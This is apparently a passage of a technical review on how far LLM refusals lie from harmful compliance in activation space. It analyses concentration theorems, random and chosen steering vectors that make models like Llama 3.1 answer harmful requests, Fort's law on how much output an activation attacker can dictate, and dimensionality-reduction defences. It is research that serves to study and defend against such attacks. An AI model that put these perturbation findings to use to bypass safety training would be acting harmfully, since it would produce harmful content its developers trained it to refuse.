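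Harmful requests also don't occupy the same place in every model. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) compared them with the main direction of variation among safe requests. They pointed farther from it in one small Qwen model and closer to it in another. Tsatsos found that when developers trained base models further to make chat or reasoning models, the direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees. This training changed how activations are distributed, but its purpose was not to widen the gap between safe and unsafe requests.

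Even a wide gap would not make an existing model robust, because Pal and colleagues' theorem shows only that a good boundary exists, and a model may not have learned it. Llorente-Saguer could separate harmful from harmless requests almost as well after others had removed the models' refusal direction. The activations for the two kinds of request still differed, but the rest of the model no longer responded to the difference by refusing.

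### Which answer fills most of the space?

Shafahi and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers only labels that take up at most half of the sphere. Suppose there are two labels, refusal and everything else, and the data are spread out as the theorem requires. If refusal takes up less than half of the sphere, most harmful requests are close to a point where the model does not refuse. If refusal takes up more than half, the theorem guarantees only that most harmless requests are close to a point where the model refuses. An attacker could use this to make the model unhelpful, but the theorem would not show that anyone could make it comply with harmful requests.

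A model that refuses on most of the sphere may still answer most real requests, because those requests may occupy a tiny part of the sphere. This is also why the evenly spread class in Pal and colleagues' example can be safe. With the boundary at 0.8 radians, its label covers nearly the whole sphere, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

Nonsense is a third possible label, alongside refusal and compliance. It plausibly takes up more than half of the sphere, since most vectors there are unlike any that text produces. Refusal and compliance would then each take up less than half, so the theorem would cover both, but the nearby points it guarantees could all be nonsense.

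Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' theorem about forcing one chosen label could guarantee compliance, but only if every label keeps at least some fixed share of the space as the number of dimensions grows. They consider this reasonable for images because a classifier divides the whole cube among a fixed number of labels. With ten labels, the average share is a tenth. There is no similar reason to expect coherent compliance with one particular request to keep a fixed share. If its share shrinks as a 60-degree cap's does, the step needed on a sphere is 0.54 radians longer by the formula above, and widening the model does not reduce this extra distance.

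### What is the right answer for an activation that no text produces?

Under the error-region definition, an altered input is an adversarial example only if the model's label is wrong for the altered input itself. This definition is hard to apply to activations. People can look at an altered photograph and judge the right label, but nobody can judge the right answer for an activation that no text produces. We could give it the right answer for the nearest activation that text does produce, but which one is nearest depends on how we measure distance. If the nearest activations belong to the two questions about killing, a small change in the distance measure could change the right answer from help to refusal.

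The theorems about existing mistakes avoid this problem if the mistakes are harmful requests that the model already answers without an attack. The attacker can then aim for an activation that a real prompt produces, but the model answers that prompt instead of the original one. For example, if an attacker moves all the activations of a request about explosives to those of a request about picking locks, the model explains how to pick locks.

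The prediction-change definition counts any change of label as a successful attack. It doesn't require a right answer, but it counts useless replies as successes. For security, the best choice is the definition Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call corrupted-instance, which compares the reply with the right answer to the original request. The attacker still wants the same forbidden information, so the right answer is still a refusal, whatever the altered activation might mean on its own. Experiments on refusal come close to this definition when researchers check that a reply is both coherent and harmful.

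### The same doubts arose about images

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 numbers each), giving them nearly as many dimensions as the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 (3,072). Classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool than classifiers of the digits, even after training on perturbed images. Neighbouring pixels in the enlarged digits are strongly correlated, so each class of digits occupies much less of the cube and has a higher peak density. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the images mattered more than the number of dimensions.

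In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of the vulnerability the theorems could explain. They searched for a set that contains a given share of the images but grows as little as possible when every image an attacker could move into it is added. If a classifier made mistakes only in the original set, an attacker could cause errors only on images in the enlarged set, so the theorems cannot guarantee a failure rate higher than the enlarged set's share of the images.

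For CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value, the best set they found grew from 14.2% to 29.2% of the test images. A network that other researchers had trained on perturbed images had a similar ordinary error rate, 12.7%, but failed on 53.0% of images under attack. Much of its weakness therefore had some other cause. For handwritten digits, the gap between the set and the network was small, 8.3% against 10.7%. When they instead limited the straight-line length of the change, which is also the usual measure for activations, the gap was much larger, 2.1% against 20% for the most robust network they compared.

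This method needs only a sample of points and a distance measure, so in principle it would also work on activations. But the search finds one possible set of mistakes, and Mahloujifar and colleagues stress that training a classifier to make only those mistakes might be very hard or even impossible.

### Can an attacker leave the region that text reaches?

A defender of the theorems might reply that an attacker can move outside the region where the data lie. Shafahi and colleagues make this point about images that lie on a surface with no volume. The attacker can first add random noise, which in effect gives the surface volume, and then add a chosen perturbation. Moving outside the data is even easier with activations, because an attacker can set them directly.

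But the noise also counts towards the size of the attack. Thickening a 60-degree cap by 5 degrees leaves its rim 25 degrees from the equator, so the noise and the remaining move add up to the same 30 degrees as moving directly from the original rim. Pal and colleagues' definition of robustness also includes every point within ε of an input, whether or not any data lie there. If a boundary is far from both classes, moving off the data doesn't help an attacker.

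The reply is stronger against the boundaries that models learn. Ordinary training corrects a model only at activations that its training text produces, so the boundary need not run through the middle of the empty space between harmful and harmless requests. It could pass very close to either group.

Image classifiers can be easy to attack even when their data is far too localised for the theorems to guarantee that small changes will fool them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class of images in the smallest box aligned with its main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the average box had a volume of about exp(−2.91n), where n is the number of colour values in an image, 27,648. For a class with this little volume, Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee begins only when the mean squared change per colour value exceeds about 0.93, out of a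 possible 1. Real attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

Attacks also became easier as the number of dimensions grew. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues raised the image resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust classifier on 90% of images fell about sixfold for photographs of food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this.

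## What do random perturbations reveal about how near compliance lies?

The concentration theorems require data with a known distribution, and nobody knows exactly how a model's activations are distributed. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding many random vectors to one activation, because they choose the distribution of those vectors. An isoperimetric inequality then applies to the perturbed activations, whatever the model is like. The share of them that switch the model from refusing to complying limits how far the rest can be from activations that do.

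### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They added noise to an image x₀, drawing each coordinate of the noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy images that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is below a half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong is at most

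−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

with Φ⁻¹ as in Gilmer and colleagues' theorem about the two spheres. As in the proof for the cube, the slowest-growing region is everything on one side of a flat cut, and the formula gives the distance to such a cut.

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error. That distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions n, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n. For small colour photographs made of 3,072 numbers, that length is about 5.5. The nearest error to a typical noisy image is therefore more than 20 times closer than the original image is.

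The theorem covers the noisy images but not x₀, the clean image at the centre of the noise. If the boundary near x₀ is flat, which it need not be, x₀ is also exactly −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) from the nearest error. To test this prediction, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused 1% errors for each image, then searched for the error nearest the clean image. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one photograph, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies as a particular breed of dog when the noise had length 31.4. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error 0.246 from the clean photograph, and the search found one at 0.189.

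The exceptions were networks that other researchers had trained on deliberately perturbed images. One of these, for colour photographs, had errors farther from its clean images than predicted for a flat boundary. Another, for handwritten digits, resisted small deliberate changes better than an ordinary network but did no better on images with random noise. So training can move errors farther from clean inputs without making them rarer under random noise.

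### Steering in random directions

For language models, the most useful error rates come from the February 2026 version of a study by Korznikov and colleagues. They tested 1,000 random directions, in addition to the concept directions, on the same 100 harmful requests. The requests span ten categories, and the models refused all of them without steering. The researchers steered at the middle layer and did not steer formatting tokens.

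At the highest perturbation strengths that left scores on the general-knowledge exam (MMLU) nearly unchanged, 4.6% of the 100,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B were harmful (strength 0.75), as were 3.8% of those from Qwen2.5 7B (strength 0.5). Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for requests about sexual content or economic harm to 13% for fraud and deception. People checked 100 replies that the automatic judge had labeled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels, so replies wrongly labeled harmful account for little of the overall rate.

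In a separate test with a single request, the rate for Llama reached 18% at strength 2.0. Perturbing late layers had much less effect than perturbing early or middle ones, which suggests that whether the model refuses is largely determined by then.

The random vectors that succeed have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request, which keeps whatever the vectors share and shrinks the rest. At a strength tuned on that request, the average vector made Falcon3 7B comply with 63.4% of the other 99 requests, compared with 5.7% for single random vectors. On Llama 3.1 70B it reached 50.4%, about double the random rate, but on Qwen2.5 32B it did worse than random vectors. A roughly flat boundary between refusal and compliance would explain the successes, because a vector crosses a flat boundary whenever its component in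 one direction is large enough. If the boundaries for different requests have similar orientations, the same average vector will cross many of them.

### How close are steered activations to compliance?

Ford and colleagues' inequality can be applied to these rates. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors of length 0.75 are almost indistinguishable from bell-curve noise with σ = 0.75/√4,096 = 0.75/64, or about 0.0117, taking the average activation length as the unit. Suppose that 4.6% of these vectors flip the model on some request. Φ⁻¹(0.046) is −1.685, so for half of all the vectors there is a successful one within

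0.75 × 1.685 / 64 ≈ 0.020.

After a random push of 0.75, a further change of at most 2% of the average activation length is enough to reach compliance for half of the random vectors. This change is the same for every token because the experiment adds one vector to all of them. The full form of the inequality shows that 4.7% is enough for 99% of the vectors. For Qwen2.5 7B, which has a width of 3,584, the corresponding distance at a 3.8% compliance rate is 1.5%.

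The result depends only weakly on the success rate:

| Share of random vectors that flip the model | Further change that is enough for half of them |
|---|---|
| 13% | 1.3% |
| 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.6% |
| One in a million | 5.6% |

Reducing the rate from 4.6% to one in a million would therefore increase the distance less than threefold. Unlike the earlier theorems, this result requires only a measured rate.

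These small distances also weaken an inference that Korznikov and colleagues drew. They found cosines close to zero between the most harmful concept directions and a known direction for switching off refusal, and concluded that the concept directions don't work simply by lining up with it. But if the boundary is flat and 2% away, a vector of length 0.75 can cross it with a cosine of only 0.020/0.75, or 0.026, to the direction that leads straight across. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't rule out that a concept direction works by lining up slightly with the refusal-suppressing direction. The signs of the cosines are better evidence, because three of the seven most harmful concept directions pointed slightly away from that direction, so at least those three must have worked in some other way.

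### What the 2% figure leaves out

The inequality applies to each request separately, but the 4.6% rate is an average over 100 requests. The average would be the same if random vectors flipped half of the requests 9.2% of the time and never flipped the other half, and the inequality would then put no limit on the distance to compliance for the second half. In a category with ten requests, a rate of 0.1% means ten harmful replies out of 10,000, and all ten could come from one request.

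The check on the automatic judge gives some reason to think that few requests completely resist random steering. For each of the 100 requests, Korznikov and colleagues picked a reply from a randomly steered Llama that the judge had called harmful, and people confirmed that 94 of these replies were harmful. Random steering therefore made Llama comply with at least 94 of the requests at least once. They don't give the steering strengths used for this check, so it doesn't establish a compliance rate at a strength of 0.75.

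A more serious limit is that the 2% is measured from an activation that a random push has already turned by 37 degrees. Suppose that no perturbation of the clean activation shorter than 0.7 times its length produced compliance, and that longer ones did so only in some directions. Random vectors of relative length 0.75 could still succeed 4.6% of the time, and the inequality would still hold. In high dimensions, almost none of the noise lands near the clean activation, so the success rate can't show whether small perturbations would produce compliance.

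An attacker who starts from the clean activation has to make the whole change, which is still about 0.75 with the extra 2% included. Let r(q) be the smallest relative size of a change that flips the model on a request q. These experiments show directly that r(q) is at most about 0.75 for any request that some vector flipped. r(q) would be as low as 0.02 only if the boundary were roughly flat.

Testing weaker random vectors would not show how near compliance lies. If Llama's boundary for some request were flat and 2% away, random vectors of relative size 0.25 would cross it about once in five million attempts. A thousand attempts at that strength would therefore probably all fail, whether the clean activation is 2% from compliance or 70%. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to choose the direction of the push.

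### Noise as long as the activation itself

In a second study, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report far higher success rates from random noise. They perturbed 12 open models on 100 harmful requests. They describe the perturbations as small and conclude that safety training leaves refusal vulnerable to minor shifts in a model's activations.

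Each perturbation is as long as the activation it perturbs, so its relative size is exactly 1. Gu and colleagues draw a random vector and rescale it so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's entries. This fixes its length, because the squared length of any vector with d entries is d × (mean² + standard deviation²). The toy activation (2, 4, 4, 8) has a mean of 4.5 and a squared standard deviation of 4.75, so its squared length is 4 × (20.25 + 4.75) = 100 and its length is 10. Any other four-entry vector with that mean and standard deviation also has a length of 10.

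Gu and colleagues introduced the rescaling to keep the replies readable, which it did. Without it, a random vector in Llama 3.1 8B has a length of about 64 regardless of the activation's length, and the model's replies had an average perplexity (a measure of how surprising each word is) of about 620,000. The average was 700 with rescaling and 890 with no perturbation. So the rescaled vectors are small compared with unscaled noise, but not compared with the activations.

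The way they count successes raises the figures further. They perturb each layer separately, and their main score counts a request as broken if the attack works at any layer. That score is 0.89 for the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.96 for that of Llama 3.1 8B. At the single layer where the attack works best, the rates are 0.45 and 0.41.

Llama has 32 layers, so the any-layer score gives the perturbations 32 chances to succeed on each request. If these attempts were independent, a success rate just under 0.10 at each layer would produce the score of 0.96. But the perturbations tend to succeed on the same requests at several layers, so the average success rate per layer must be higher than that, though no higher than the best layer's 0.41.

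Counting a request as broken if the attack works at any layer also compounds the judge's errors. Gu and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 100 replies. If it wrongly labeled 5% of harmless replies harmful, and those errors were independent, 81% of requests would count as broken even if no attack had worked. The true false-positive rate may be much lower, since the judge found few harmful replies from the unperturbed chat models, but garbled replies are probably harder to judge than plain refusals.

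Gu and colleagues also tried perturbations of the same length in a chosen direction, which they calculated from how the model's activations affect the probability of a harmful reply. At the best layer, this raised the success rate from 0.41 to 0.82 for Llama and from 0.45 to 0.74 for Qwen. Direction matters, but they don't report how short the chosen perturbation could be before it stopped working, which is needed to determine r(q).

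### Why do the two studies disagree?

Random vectors flipped Llama 3.1 8B 4.6% of the time in one study and 41% in the other. The choice of layer explains little of this difference. Korznikov and colleagues perturbed the middle layer, the 16th in Llama and the 14th in Qwen2.5 7B. In a benchmark that Gu and colleagues built from their successful attacks, the most vulnerable layers were nearly the same, the 17th in Llama and the 14th in Qwen.

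Some of the gap comes from using a strength of 1.0 rather than 0.75. If the boundary is flat, a rate of 4.6% at 0.75 becomes about 10% at 1.0, which leaves a factor of four unexplained.

The two studies also perturb different tokens. Korznikov and colleagues add the same vector to every token, including those in the request. Gu and colleagues leave most of the request unperturbed and perturb the activation again before each new token of the reply. They found that success rises as the reply gets longer, since each perturbation is another chance to disrupt a refusal. Leaving the request mostly intact may also matter, because a model that has misread a request is less likely to answer it.

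The higher figure is partly due to luck. Korznikov and colleagues average across 1,000 directions, whereas Gu and colleagues report the best of 32 layers from a single random seed, which can favour a layer whose noise happened to work well. When Gu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with three seeds, the best-layer rates were 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65.

The requests and the judges differ too, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues' figures look less alarming but are more useful for estimating distance, because the isoperimetric inequality requires a success rate for each request, and measuring that takes many random vectors per request. A 41% success rate from one attempt per request could mean that the attack works 41% of the time on every request, or that it always works on 41 out of 100 requests and never on the other 59.

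### Do models resist small changes to their own activations?

A clean activation may be more robust to perturbation than the noisy activations around it. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In 50 steps, they moved the last token's activation after the first layer from its value for one passage to its value for the other, and measured how the model's final activation changed. It hardly changed near either end, in what they call stable regions, and jumped somewhere in between.

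In networks with random weights, the output changed steadily along the whole line. The jumps appeared during training and became steeper as training continued. They were also steeper in larger models, over a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not. When two passages meant nearly the same thing, such as a cloud of mist and a cloud of dust, the smallest model's output changed steadily between them, as if both passages lay in the same region.

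If refusals lie in stable regions of this kind, the activation from an unaltered harmful request has a margin of safety, which it loses when pushed far from its usual place. But Janiak and colleagues did not test refusal, and they measured only along lines from one real activation to another. A region can extend a long way towards other real activations and still have an edge close by in an unusual direction. For example, the network in Ford and colleagues' study almost never made the dog error on the photograph under noise of length 31.4, but a chosen change of length 0.189 caused it.

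Activations leave the flat region sooner in some directions than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied directions that run from a model's average activation for one concept to its average for a contrasting one, for instance from sentences about "he" to sentences about "she". The refusal direction is computed in the same way from harmless and harmful requests. The researchers rotated activations in an early layer towards such directions, keeping the length constant, and recorded the angle at which the output changed by more than a set amount. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions.

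Suppose the effect of a change depended only on its size, once each direction was rescaled by how sensitive the model is to it alone. A mixture of directions would then take effect at the same rescaled size as a single direction, and the results would fit a curve with exponent 2. An exponent above 2 means that mixtures must be larger to take effect. The median exponent was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random directions, and the exponent for concept directions was above 2 in all six models tested.

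Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the flat regions as error correction. Models are thought to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be perpendicular, and each active concept adds a little noise to the others. To compute with these representations, a model has to suppress the noise, which is a mixture of many directions, while still responding to a clear signal along one direction. They acknowledge that the flat regions could have other causes, such as a general robustness learned in training or a mechanism that pulls unusual activations back towards normal ones.

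The measured effect is modest. With an exponent of 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be pushed only 5% further than either direction alone. If the same rule held for 4,096 perpendicular directions of equal sensitivity, an even mixture would need to go about 1.7 times as far as any one of them alone. Error correction of this kind would protect a model more from random noise than from an attacker, who can push along a single concept direction. In one example, turning activations by 20 degrees towards the feminine end of the gender direction, a change of relative size 0.35, changed whom the model's story was about.

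### Refusals under a chosen push

The most direct test on clean activations comes from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), which studied a different kind of refusal. Kazei asked small models about events too recent for them to know about. They sometimes declined to answer and sometimes made something up. Kazei pushed the activation of the question's last token once, before the model wrote anything, and checked whether refusals turned into answers.

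In Gemma 2 2B, between 26 and 30 of 30 refusals survived pushes of relative size 0.31 and 0.92, even when the push went directly against the model's own refusal direction. In Qwen3 1.7B, the result depended on the direction. At a relative size of about 0.3, 29 or 30 of 30 refusals survived random pushes, but only 6 to 12 survived pushes against any of three refusal directions, each found by a different method. For most of those refusals, the smallest perturbation that flips them is therefore no larger than about 0.3, although testing only random noise of that size would have made them look secure.

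Gemma's resistance is limited evidence because Kazei tried only one refusal direction there. In Qwen, the results depended heavily on how the direction was found. The clearest comparison comes from pushing made-up answers the other way, towards refusal. At a relative size of 0.12, a direction found by training a classifier made 22% of the replies begin like a refusal, compared with 54% for one optimised for that effect. At 0.21, the figures were 29% and 97%. A better direction might succeed in Gemma where the first one failed.

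Changing the first word is easier than changing the whole reply. When nearly every reply from Qwen began like a refusal, only about a third ended as one, and the rest went on to give an answer. Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations after the final layer, where little computation remains before the next word, so the boundary there is likely to be much simpler than in the middle layers that Korznikov and colleagues perturbed. Refusing to guess about a recent event may not use the same mechanism as refusing to help with a crime, and Kazei did not test whether the two share a direction.

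## Does a wider model give an attacker more control?

The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has a width of 16,384, four times that of the 8B version. If activations were spread out as the concentration theorems require, the relative size of the perturbation needed to flip a model's output would halve with each fourfold increase in width. A second argument about width is based on how many numbers an attacker can set and how many outcomes there are to choose from, rather than on distances.

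### Counting inputs against outputs

A classifier of small colour photographs takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs one of ten labels. Fort suggests that this mismatch is a key reason such classifiers are easy to attack. The regions for different labels commonly border one another when a space has many more dimensions than labels, but most pairs of regions share no border when labels far outnumber dimensions, and the attacker's chosen label may not be near a typical point.

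In a language model, an experimenter can vary both sides of this comparison. If every possible continuation of t tokens counts as a separate label, a vocabulary of V tokens gives V^t labels. The attacker sets the activations of a tokens, each made of d numbers stored with p bits, and so controls a·d·p bits. Naming one particular continuation takes t·log₂V bits. Fort assumes that fixing one bit of output always costs the same number of input bits, χ, which he calls the attack resistance. The longest continuation that the attacker can dictate, t_max, then satisfies a·d·p = χ·t_max·log₂V, or

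t_max = κ·a, with κ = d·p / (χ·log₂V).

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can dictate. Two refinements follow from the same counting. If the attacker may change only a fraction f of the numbers, the input bits shrink by that fraction. If one perturbation must work on n prompts at once, each with its own target, there are n times as many output bits to fix. The full law is

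t_max = κ·f·a / n.

To test the law, Fort used random tokens for both the prompt and the target continuation. He added a perturbation to the embeddings, optimized it with 300 steps of gradient-based search, and counted an attack as successful only if every target token became the model's top prediction. He defined t_max as the target length at which half the attacks succeeded. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, twelve combinations of a, f and n all followed the law.

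| Model | Width d | Multiplier κ | Resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |

For the smallest Pythia model, an attacker who changes one token's activations controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and specifying each output token takes 15.6 bits. If the resistance χ were 1, the attacker could control 525 output tokens. The measured number was 24, so χ is about 22.

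Width clearly matters, since κ grew fivefold between widths of 512 and 2,048 in one family. But something about how developers build and train a model matters about as much. The three models of width 2,048 have multipliers of 43, 78 and 128, and from Pythia 1.4B to 2.8B, κ falls by 18% even though the width rises by a quarter. Fort, by contrast, emphasises how little χ varies across models whose parameter counts span two orders of magnitude.

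By the same counting, if an attacker to Pythia 70M can change only words, κ should fall to 15.6/8,192, or about 0.002, of its value for activations. Fort needed about eight chosen tokens to force one output token, which makes κ about 0.12, or 0.005 of the value for activations. Per bit, tokens were therefore 2.6 times as effective as activations. This makes sense because the model learned to respond to tokens, and most of the vectors an attacker can create did not occur in training. Fort searched for the tokens greedily, one position at a time, so a better search might widen this advantage.

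### Control is not closeness

Fort did not limit the length of his perturbations, and he lists size-limited ones as future work. In his standard experiments, the attacker also controlled every token of the prompt, so the attack did not have to preserve any of the original request. The multiplier therefore measures how much an attacker can dictate with unlimited changes. It need not be related to r(q), the smallest relative perturbation size that flips the model.

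Suppose we altered a model to ignore every change shorter than half the activation's length but left its behaviour otherwise unchanged. Fort's attack could use longer perturbations, so κ would barely change, but no perturbation with a relative size below 0.5 would cause a flip. The argument about neighbouring regions has the same gap, because two regions can share a border far from every activation that text produces.

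In the Pythia models, an attacker must control between 15 and 24 of an activation's numbers to dictate one token. At that rate, forcing a reply to open with five chosen tokens would take about 75 to 120 numbers. A model with a width of 512 already has several times as many. If this count were all that mattered, even very narrow models would be easy to attack, and going from a width of 4,096 to 8,192 would give an attacker no useful extra control. However, the models Fort tested had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and none had been trained to refuse requests, so the attacks didn't have to overcome that kind of resistance.

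### Later measurements on larger models

The closest replication comes from research on text compression. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one freely chosen vector in front of a text and tuned the vector until the model reproduced the text. One vector was enough for Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book. Part of that result comes from the model's ability to predict English, so they also tested random words, where the vector raised the number of correctly predicted tokens by 623.

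Kuratov and colleagues' results support Fort's law within one model family. On random words, Llama 3.2 1B, which has a width of 2,048, gained 295 tokens, and the 8B model, which is twice as wide, gained 2.1 times as many. Assuming 16-bit numbers, the resistance is about 6.5 for the smaller model and 6.2 for the larger. The law fits less well across families. Pythia 1.4B is as wide as Llama 3.2 1B but gained only 144 tokens. Like Fort, Kuratov and colleagues also found a dip at Pythia 2.8B, which reproduced 128 tokens of book text, while the narrower 1.4B model reproduced 160. They suspect that the larger Pythia models had too little training for their size. If so, better training gives an attacker more control at the same width.

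Control also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. In Llama 3.2 1B, 16 vectors reproduced 7,168 tokens. Mamba models, which have no attention, gave similar results, so this control isn't specific to transformers.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports that capacity rose with every increase in depth, as well as with width, in models cut off after their first few layers and briefly trained to repair the cut. The study attributes this capacity to how easily the vectors steer a model through its attention, overriding its normal computation instead of summarising the text. Putting one of these vectors in front of a prompt almost destroyed the model's ability to generate useful answers, even with the original text still present, so an attacker who wants a competent answer to a harmful request needs an intervention that disrupts the model less.

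Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, made models produce hundreds of chosen tokens in a single pass from two tuned vectors. Many different vectors worked for any given text, and they formed connected, local regions. This fits Fort's picture of a space divided into cells, but it doesn't show how far a typical prompt is from the cell an attacker wants.

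### Are concepts easier to find in a wider model?

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* that wide models represent abstract concepts such as safety along single directions, and that an attacker can find such a direction from examples and shift the model's activations along it. In their view, scaling models up makes them more capable but also easier to steer past their safety training.

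Their first evidence concerns emotion, because the smallest models they used had no safety-trained version. They plotted final-layer activations for prompts with positive and negative emotions along the two directions of greatest variation. The two groups separated in models wider than 3,000 and overlapped in narrower ones. Linear classifiers tested on emotions left out of their training were clearly more accurate in models wider than about 2,000.

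The models in this comparison came from different families, and the wider ones generally had more parameters and better training, so width may not be the cause. Plotting along only two directions can also hide a separation between groups. Harmful and harmless requests looked mixed in the plot for Gemma 1.1 7B, a wide, safety-trained model, but separated once Teo and colleagues added a third direction.

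The theoretical part of the argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of rules can fit meaningless labels. Take N activations x₁ to x_N and give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A linear rule multiplies an activation by a weight vector w, whose length is at most L. The complexity is the best average agreement between rule and labels, averaged over the coin tosses, and the bound takes three steps:

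1. The best w points along the sum of all σᵢxᵢ, so the best agreement is L/N times the length of that sum.
2. The signs are random, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the expected length of the sum is at most the square root of the total of the squared lengths |xᵢ|².
3. If each of an activation's d numbers follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, its squared length is about d. The total is about N·d, and the complexity is at most about L·√(N·d)/N = L·√(d/N).

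With 200 examples, this bound is 4.5L at a width of 4,096 and 3.2L at 2,048. Teo and colleagues conclude that compressing activations into fewer dimensions should make an effective steering vector harder to find.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a set of rules that can fit coin tosses can also overfit. Learning theorists value low complexity because a rule fitted to a sample will then probably work on new cases. Taken alone, a larger bound suggests that an attacker on a wider model needs more examples to find a direction that works in general.

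The factor √d also comes entirely from the assumption that wider activations are longer. If we rescale every activation to length 1, as we must to talk about relative size, the total in the second step is N and the bound becomes L/√N, which does not depend on the width. As with Llorente-Saguer's scores, we cannot infer a distance even from perfect separation.

A direction that separates two groups does not necessarily steer the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports classifiers that were over 93% accurate at every layer examined, while steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering depended on whether a direction lined up with the directions the model uses to produce its output.

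### Squeezing activations through fewer dimensions

Teo and colleagues tested their idea with two defences. The first applies a random projection to the vectors that attention compares, usually halving their number of dimensions in one attention head per layer. The second adds a bottleneck after the first layer to compress each activation to half its width and then expand it again. They then trained both kinds of model to refuse harmful requests.

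The attack steers activations along the refusal direction. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests refused, and the score on a set of school math problems without any attack.

| | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, original model, no attack | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Refusals under attack, original model | 3% | 41% | 11% |
| Refusals under attack, attention projection | 94% | 90% | 89% |
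| Refusals under attack, bottleneck | 95% | 82% | 23% |
| Mathematics, original model | 24% | 51% | 82% |
| Mathematics, attention projection | 2% | 15% | 28% |
| Mathematics, bottleneck | 21% | 45% | 28% |

The share of replies that an automatic safety classifier labeled safe changed in the same way. For Llama under attack, it rose from 14% to 96% with the projection and 97% with the bottleneck. Some of Llama's improvement came from the extra training, which by itself raised its refusals under attack to between 55% and 66%. The extra training did little or nothing for the other two models.

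The bottleneck in Llama is the most impressive result, since it restored refusals with little loss of mathematical ability. It failed in Qwen, which lost most of its mathematical ability and still refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. The attention projection protected all three models but badly damaged their mathematical ability, and it made Llama refuse 28% of harmless requests when there was no attack.

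The smaller number of dimensions probably doesn't explain the protection. The attention projection leaves the residual stream, where the attack takes place, at its full width. Moving the projection to a different head cut Llama's refusal rate under attack from 94% to as low as 55%, below the 66% from extra training alone. Moving the bottleneck from the first layer to the last cut the rate from 95% to 45%. Neither move changed the number of dimensions, so the protection must depend on where the projection is and how the model adapts to it.

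The result for Qwen2 0.5B, the narrowest safety-trained model in the study, is also evidence against the theory. This model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly than the larger models do, so by the theory it should have been harder to steer. But under the same attack it refused 1% of harmful requests, compared with 11% for Qwen2 7B.

The tests also covered only attackers who steer along the refusal direction or ablate it. An attacker could instead search for the perturbation that works best on the defended model. In Kazei's experiments, directions found by such a search were often far more effective than those found by training a classifier. The defences gave no protection against an existing text attack, which succeeded on 42% of requests to the original Llama, 43% with the bottleneck and 53% with the attention projection.

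### The same pictures at different resolutions

Image researchers can change the number of dimensions while keeping the content the same, which nobody can do as cleanly with language models. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks at four resolutions, the highest with 39 times as many dimensions as the lowest.

The reported figures are mean squared changes per colour value, so the relative size of an attack is proportional to their square root. As resolution rose, the relative size needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of pictures fell by a factor of 2.4 for photographs of food, 3.9 for photographs of seeds and 4.7 for AI-generated pictures. If the pictures were spread evenly over a cube, it should have fallen by a factor of √39, or about 6.2. So attacks become easier with more dimensions, but more slowly than concentration of measure would predict,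 and by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

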